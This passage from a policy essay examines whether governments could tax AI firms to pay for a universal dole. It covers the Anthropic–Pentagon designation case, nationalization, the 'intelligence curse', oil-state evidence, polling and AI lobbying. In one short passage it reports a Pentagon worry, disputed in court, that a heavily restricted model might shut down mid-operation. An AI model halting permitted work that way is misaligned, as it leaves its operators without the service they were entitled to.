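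After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on February 27 to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed in early March. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

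Courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures in March and struck most of them down in August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond the law on supply chain risks.

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one on September 25. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. Lin had found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems.

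Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

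The government turned out to need Anthropic as well. On March 4, the day after the designation was dated, a senior defense official wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

Anthropic's revenue also kept growing rapidly. But Lin had suspended the broadest measures after a month, so the growth does not show that the company could have survived a full ban on dealing with military contractors. The threat to its customers was far more serious than losing its own contract.

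An AI firm that refused to pay tax would have a weaker legal case than Anthropic had. Lin ruled for Anthropic largely because the government had punished it for its speech and skipped required procedures. A firm that keeps money it owes is not engaging in protected speech, the IRS has well-established collection procedures, and section 7421 bars most lawsuits to stop it from collecting.

The government would also have a weak legal case if it used a supply chain designation to collect tax. The law that Lin considered defines the risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting national security systems, and refusing to pay tax does not fit that definition. Her ruling would also make it harder to punish a firm for publicly opposing a proposed tax, though the appeals court's decision makes that protection less certain.

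### Whether the state could take over the firm

Nationalization would give the state all of an AI firm's profit, but the president probably could not order it alone. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. Woodruff, of Redwood Research, notes that the sections of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed such a seizure have expired. Congress could pass a new law, but the Constitution would still require the government to pay the owners, normally at market value.

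Compensation removes much of the financial gain. Suppose the government buys an AI firm for its market value of $500 billion, borrows the money at 4%, and the firm earns $30 billion a year before tax:

| | Firm earns $30 billion | Firm earns $15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Government owns the firm and pays $20 billion in interest | Gains $10 billion | Loses $5 billion |
| Government taxes the profit at 33% | Gains $9.9 billion | Gains $5.0 billion |

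Nationalization pays off if profits turn out much higher than investors expected, but the public would be betting borrowed money on AI. The tax raises almost as much in that case and is much safer if profits disappoint.

Another objection is that the state might pay for the firm and then lose what made it valuable. jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a leading AI developer, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that such a company depends on a few researchers whose knowledge nobody has written down. They can easily change jobs, because California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Many are already rich and care more about their work than about more money.

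In the essay's hypothetical scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove safety restrictions from a model. Employees work more slowly, then three or four important researchers leave within a month. Investors become nervous, and the company can no longer pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government rescues it in return for seats on the board, and ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

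No government has taken over a leading AI developer, so we have no direct evidence of how many researchers would leave if one did. A state-owned firm could offer high pay to keep them. But buying out the shareholders would turn many employees' shares into cash, which would make it easier for them to quit.

If the firm lost researchers and could no longer produce competitive models, its profits would fall quickly. In the earlier example, a model's earnings halve every six months, so they would fall from $8 billion in the first year to $2 billion in the second and $0.5 billion in the third. The government would have paid for decades of expected profit but received only a few years of it.

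jhallard also gives a reason why this obstacle may shrink. AI developers are trying to automate their own research, and a firm that depends on 15 executives and many AI systems would be easier to control than one that depends on 200 researchers. The government could replace executives through the board, as it could not replace a whole research staff. If so, the state's power to take over AI firms would grow at the same time as the need for a dole.

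A state can collect tax without this kind of control. The IRS can take money from the firm's bank accounts, or payments due from its customers, without understanding how the firm trains its models. The employees in jhallard's scenario leave because the government forces them to build something they object to, and an overdue tax bill would give them much less reason to leave. A tax that made their shares nearly worthless might still drive some of them away, and the state could take a stake by collecting tax in shares, but neither requires officials to run the company.

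### Pressure before a tax becomes law

An AI firm has a much better chance of avoiding a tax before Congress passes it than after. Suppose a proposed tax would cost the firm $4 billion a year for ten years. Like Brin in California, the firm could gain by spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a campaign against the tax, even if the campaign only slightly reduced the chance of it becoming law. If the tax passed and the firm refused to pay the first $4 billion, it would owe about $840 million in interest and penalties within a year, on top of the tax.

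An AI firm's lenders and shareholders would want it to pay a final tax bill because nonpayment threatens their own money, but they would want it to fight a proposed tax because they would gain if the tax were never enacted. The firm can legally campaign to defeat the proposal or to weaken it through a lower rate, a later start, an exemption for business customers, or a smaller budget for the auditors who would check its returns.

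Companies and their owners already resist taxes, as they did over Seattle's employee tax, the Microsoft audit and California's billionaire tax. Woodruff notes that AI companies have also tried to prevent regulation by threatening to relocate. Such victories do not always last. Seattle, for example, later introduced a payroll tax.

AI firms are therefore less likely to deprive a dole of money by refusing to pay the tax than by persuading Congress not to pass it. If they refuse to pay, the IRS can collect the bill with interest.

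## Whether governments would keep taxing AI firms for the public's benefit

The IRS can collect a tax only while Congress keeps it in force, and Congress also decides who gets the money. If most federal revenue came from a few AI firms and little from workers, the government might spend the money on things other than a dole, or the firms might gain enough influence to get Congress to cut the tax.

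### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays, that AI could remove a government's reasons to look after its people. They think powerful organizations take care of ordinary people because people bring them revenue and can threaten their hold on power.

If a government spends $200,000 on a child's schooling and the child grows up to take a job paying $60,000 a year, the government collects about $14,000 a year in income and payroll tax, or $560,000 over forty years. If AI does that job instead, the tax comes from an AI firm whether or not the child went to school, so schooling becomes a pure expense for the government, like the dole.

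People would also be less able to threaten those in power. A strike has no effect if nobody needs the strikers' labor, and an automated army would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Competition between countries would discourage a dole too, because a state that spends its AI revenue on one has less left for chips and weapons than a rival that doesn't.

Drago and Laine support this with examples of technology changing who holds power. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Ironworking later made it possible to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and economic inequality fell. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* similarly argues that modern democracies share wealth partly because a strong country needs educated workers, who then demand the vote and a share of the money. Cheap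 AI labor would weaken that need.

If all this is right, a dole would depend on the goodwill of whoever controls AI. *The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 essay on the internet forum LessWrong, takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. In the essay's hypothetical, 10,000 people own all the machines that do the work, and they could trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. On this view, Altman's plan to tax companies and share the proceeds relies on the owners' benevolence.

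A commenter replied that states collect tax by force, so the plan does not depend on companies being generous. The commenter added that firms could in theory overthrow the government to avoid the tax, but the same is true of American arms makers today, and they are nowhere near able to do it. Another commenter objected that a coup now requires many people to keep a secret, any of whom might go to the FBI, whereas an "AI army doesn't snitch." The first commenter had already partly agreed, saying that human soldiers and the possibility of revolt do restrain governments, and that a country with an automated army would need stronger formal controls to replace those restraints.

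The intelligence curse is a better argument about how a government would spend AI tax revenue than about whether it would collect it. A government that is losing revenue from wage taxes has a selfish reason to tax AI firms heavily. Oil-rich autocracies are very good at collecting oil money, but some share little of it with the public.

### What happened in oil states

Drago and Laine compare AI revenue to oil revenue, which also reaches a government without much work by its citizens. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil money harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that a government with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces, so it faces less pressure to let people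 vote.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil states differ from other countries in many ways, and some were autocratic before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals.

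Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when many governments nationalized their oil industries. They found that oil did hinder democracy after that. If they are right, the harm comes from the money that reaches the government, not from the oil itself. In that case, raising the public capture rate to pay for a dole would also make the government less dependent on its citizens.

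The evidence is more encouraging for countries that are already democratic. *The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014) used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and found that dependence on resource revenue made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. *The Intelligence Curse* itself cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which also found that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not.

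Norway is the best-known example. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a competent civil service, little corruption, working courts and a critical press. When the oil money arrived, no ruler could keep it, and voters could remove a government that wasted it.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both poor autocracies in the 1970s, and both later received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, explain the difference by arguing that rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt paid for welfare to stay in power. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make such threats much less credible.

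The United States would start from a position closer to Norway's than to Oman's. But Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, according to The Intelligence Curse, so its government still needs people who work. Timor-Leste is a closer match for a government funded mainly by AI firms. It has paid for most of its budget with petroleum money for about two decades and is still a democracy. But it is small and poor, and its government still relies on human soldiers and officials. Every democracy so far has depended on its citizens for taxes, labor, or both.

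Unlike Norway's oil, American AI firms belong to private shareholders, who can oppose a tax before the government comes to depend on it. Ireland's reliance on a few foreign companies made its government so protective of them that it sided with Apple over the back taxes, but the country remained a democracy that spends heavily on public services.

### Why voters might keep the dole

People who lose their wages keep their votes, and they would have more reason than before to vote for a dole. Suppose the government pays for the universal dole with a flat tax on all income:

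gain from the dole = tax rate × (average income − own income)

GDP is about $122,000 per adult, so a 9.8% tax on income would pay every adult $12,000 a year. Someone who earns $60,000 would pay about $5,900 in tax and come out $6,100 ahead. If that person then loses the job to AI and has no other income, the gain rises to $12,000. An owner with an income of $1 million would lose about $86,000 overall. As income moves from workers to owners, more voters gain from the dole.

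American voters have not always used this power. The federal corporate tax rate fell from 46% in 1980 to 21% today, while the incomes of the rich grew much faster than most people's. Many voters knew little about the tax, cared more about other issues, or believed that lower taxes would raise their own pay.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labor has little market value, especially the elderly. They suggest that the rich can keep one another paying the taxes that fund this support. Each rich person's taxes help pay for the courts and tax officials who make the others pay, so anyone who cheats has the rest against them.

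Pensions are an optimistic comparison for a dole, however. Pensioners worked and paid taxes first, and most taxpayers expect to become pensioners. Americans aged 55 and over also own more than two thirds of household wealth, which gives them economic power. A closer comparison is Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are old or disabled. It has lasted for half a century, but a single person with more than $2,000 in savings generally can't get it. Congress left that limit unchanged from 1989 into the mid-2020s, so inflation made it stricter over time.

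A dole would also give its recipients a reason to vote to protect it. Andrea Campbell found in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security helped make older Americans unusually active in politics. When President Reagan proposed cutting benefits for early retirees in 1981, the Senate rejected the idea 96 to 0.

Alaska's dividend has been less secure, although it goes to nearly every resident. In 2016, after oil revenue fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it, and each person received $1,022. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship two years later after promising full dividends. Public support helped preserve the dividend, but legislators kept paying less than the old formula called for.

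Skeptics of the voting argument answer that groups that lose economic power rarely keep political power, and they cite the European aristocracy as an example. A sharp fall in farm incomes from the late 1870s weakened Britain's great landowners, but they could still block laws in the House of Lords. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. Two years later Parliament took away their power to veto tax laws.

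The landowners' formal rights therefore outlasted much of their wealth, but only by about thirty years. The comparison is limited because landowners were a small minority facing a growing electorate, while people on a dole could be the majority. A voting majority is much harder to push aside, but it would still need courts, officials and soldiers, or the machines that replace them, to carry out what it voted for.

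Supporters of the voting argument reply that owners depend on the law too. A shareholder cannot defend a data center alone, and owns it only because courts and police enforce the shareholder's legal claim. The commenter on *The benevolence of the butcher* sees no reason why AI should favor people with legal title to companies over a government with legal control of the army and the power to tax. Machines that reliably follow instructions might even make officials more obedient to the law. This depends on who instructs the machines, which democracies would have to settle before automating their armies.

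Some proposals would give the public more control over AI than a vote does. Trammell and Ho rank the options by how much control they offer over the capital that earns the money. A basic income offers little, a public fund that owns shares offers more, and shares owned directly by each citizen offer more still. The option they rank highest is a "kill switch" that would let citizens shut down some of the machines, much as workers can now withdraw their labor. They acknowledge that such devices would be dangerous if done badly. *The benevolence of the butcher* describes a milder version, in which each citizen would hold part of a digital key that an AI system would need before it could act.

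### What Americans say they want

Most 2026 polls find support for taxing AI firms, but less enthusiasm for spending the money on a dole. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found in July that 59% of voters would support a tax on AI companies to fund a universal basic income. Support rose to 74% when the same tax would instead pay for training displaced workers or creating jobs. Scott Santens, a basic income campaigner, replied that only a basic income would also help people who keep their jobs but earn less.

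Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,000 adults, which the polling company paid for itself. Respondents could pick any of seven policies to request from politicians. The most popular was taxing AI companies and data centers to pay every American a dividend, though fewer than half (39.9%) picked it. Free retraining was close behind at 37.3%, and only 8.7% wanted the government to do nothing.

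The wording of the question matters a great deal. In July another Verasight survey, of 1,690 adults, found 69% in favor of making AI firms hand half their stock to a public fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. That policy is far more drastic than a dividend tax but was much more popular, probably in part because respondents judged it on its own. TechRadar reports that support fell only to 64% when the question named Bernie Sanders.

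The New Republic reported that Working Families Power, a group allied with the left-wing Working Families Party, commissioned a poll of 2,511 working-class registered voters. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports results from what appears to be the same poll. It says 69% supported paying for an unemployment fund by taxing large companies that replace workers with AI. This was the least popular of the ideas listed, while 84% wanted free training for displaced workers.

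The largest survey also tested whether people still support policies after reading arguments against them. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) covers 79 economic policies that CSAIP, a group that develops policies for sharing the gains from AI, tested with the polling firm Blue Rose Research. Respondents read short arguments on both sides and then had to choose. More people still supported than opposed 61 of the 79 policies, but policies for jobs and training did significantly better than taxes, income support or public ownership.

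A one-sentence counterargument is a weaker test than a real campaign like the one against California's Proposition 40. But AI firms may face a more hostile public than in the past. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% of voters now consider large technology companies a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35% in 2019.

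These polls make a tax on AI firms look more likely than a dole. Congress could pass the tax and spend the money on training, or on jobs, as Casar's bill would. If AI leaves few jobs to train for, voters might come to support a dole, but by then those already receiving the money would want to keep it.

### What AI firms spend on politics

AI companies are spending much more on politics than they used to, though very little compared with what a tax could cost them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. At its latest rate, Nvidia alone earns $7.5 million in about fifteen minutes. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology firm, according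 to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

AI developers, executives and investors put far more money into elections, giving over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on an election if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. The 3% charge on AI revenue in Casar's bill would cost Anthropic about that much every two weeks.

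Two networks did most of the spending, and they opposed each other. Leading the Future wants light regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. (Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a related nonprofit on condition that it not use the money for elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.)

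Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent for and against Alex Bores, a candidate who had helped write the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to her Democratic opponent, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

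The cryptocurrency industry, whose methods the AI networks copied, also did badly. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that candidates backed by the two industries lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of the two industries' money came from crypto. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) argues that such groups get much of their influence from lawmakers' fear of them, and that these defeats have weakened that fear. By October even Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

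That is good news for anyone who wants to tax AI firms, but the campaigns were mainly about regulation. A tax could unite the two networks because the backers of both would have to pay it. Money may also have more influence outside elections. Few voters follow how taxable AI revenue is defined or what guidance the Treasury issues on the minimum tax, yet one piece of that guidance gained Meta more than $8 billion. Nobody has shown that lobbying produced it, but a firm with billions at stake has a strong reason to argue over details that its opponents overlook.

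### What would count as evidence

One test is whether a tax passed early keeps collecting the same share of AI firms' profit as the firms grow. Suppose Congress passes an AI tax that collects 15% of that profit when it is 2% of GDP. If profit later reaches 20% of GDP and the tax still collects 15%, voters have preserved the tax even though the firms are much richer. If exemptions have cut the share to 5%, Drago and Laine have the better case. Revenue would still have risen from 0.3% to 1% of GDP, so a government could point to record receipts even though the public's share of the profit had fallen by two thirds.

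Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's revenue. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI firms would be exposed to the curse, though it might still spend the money on its people. The United States shows no sign of this shift yet, since its corporate tax receipts have been falling.

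Government spending on people who bring in little tax revenue is more direct evidence. If a dole grows as fast as the economy after most recipients have stopped earning wages, their votes are securing the public spending that their wages used to secure. If governments let the dole fall behind and cut school budgets where AI has replaced workers, economic incentives are outweighing votes. A slump in AI profits would be especially informative, because a government short of money has to choose among the dole, its other programs and tax cuts for the firms.

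Most of this evidence would come late. If the curse is real, the public would see its share shrink only after losing some of its power to object. People who take the argument seriously therefore have a reason to want the tax, and legal protection for the dole, in place while the government still depends on workers.
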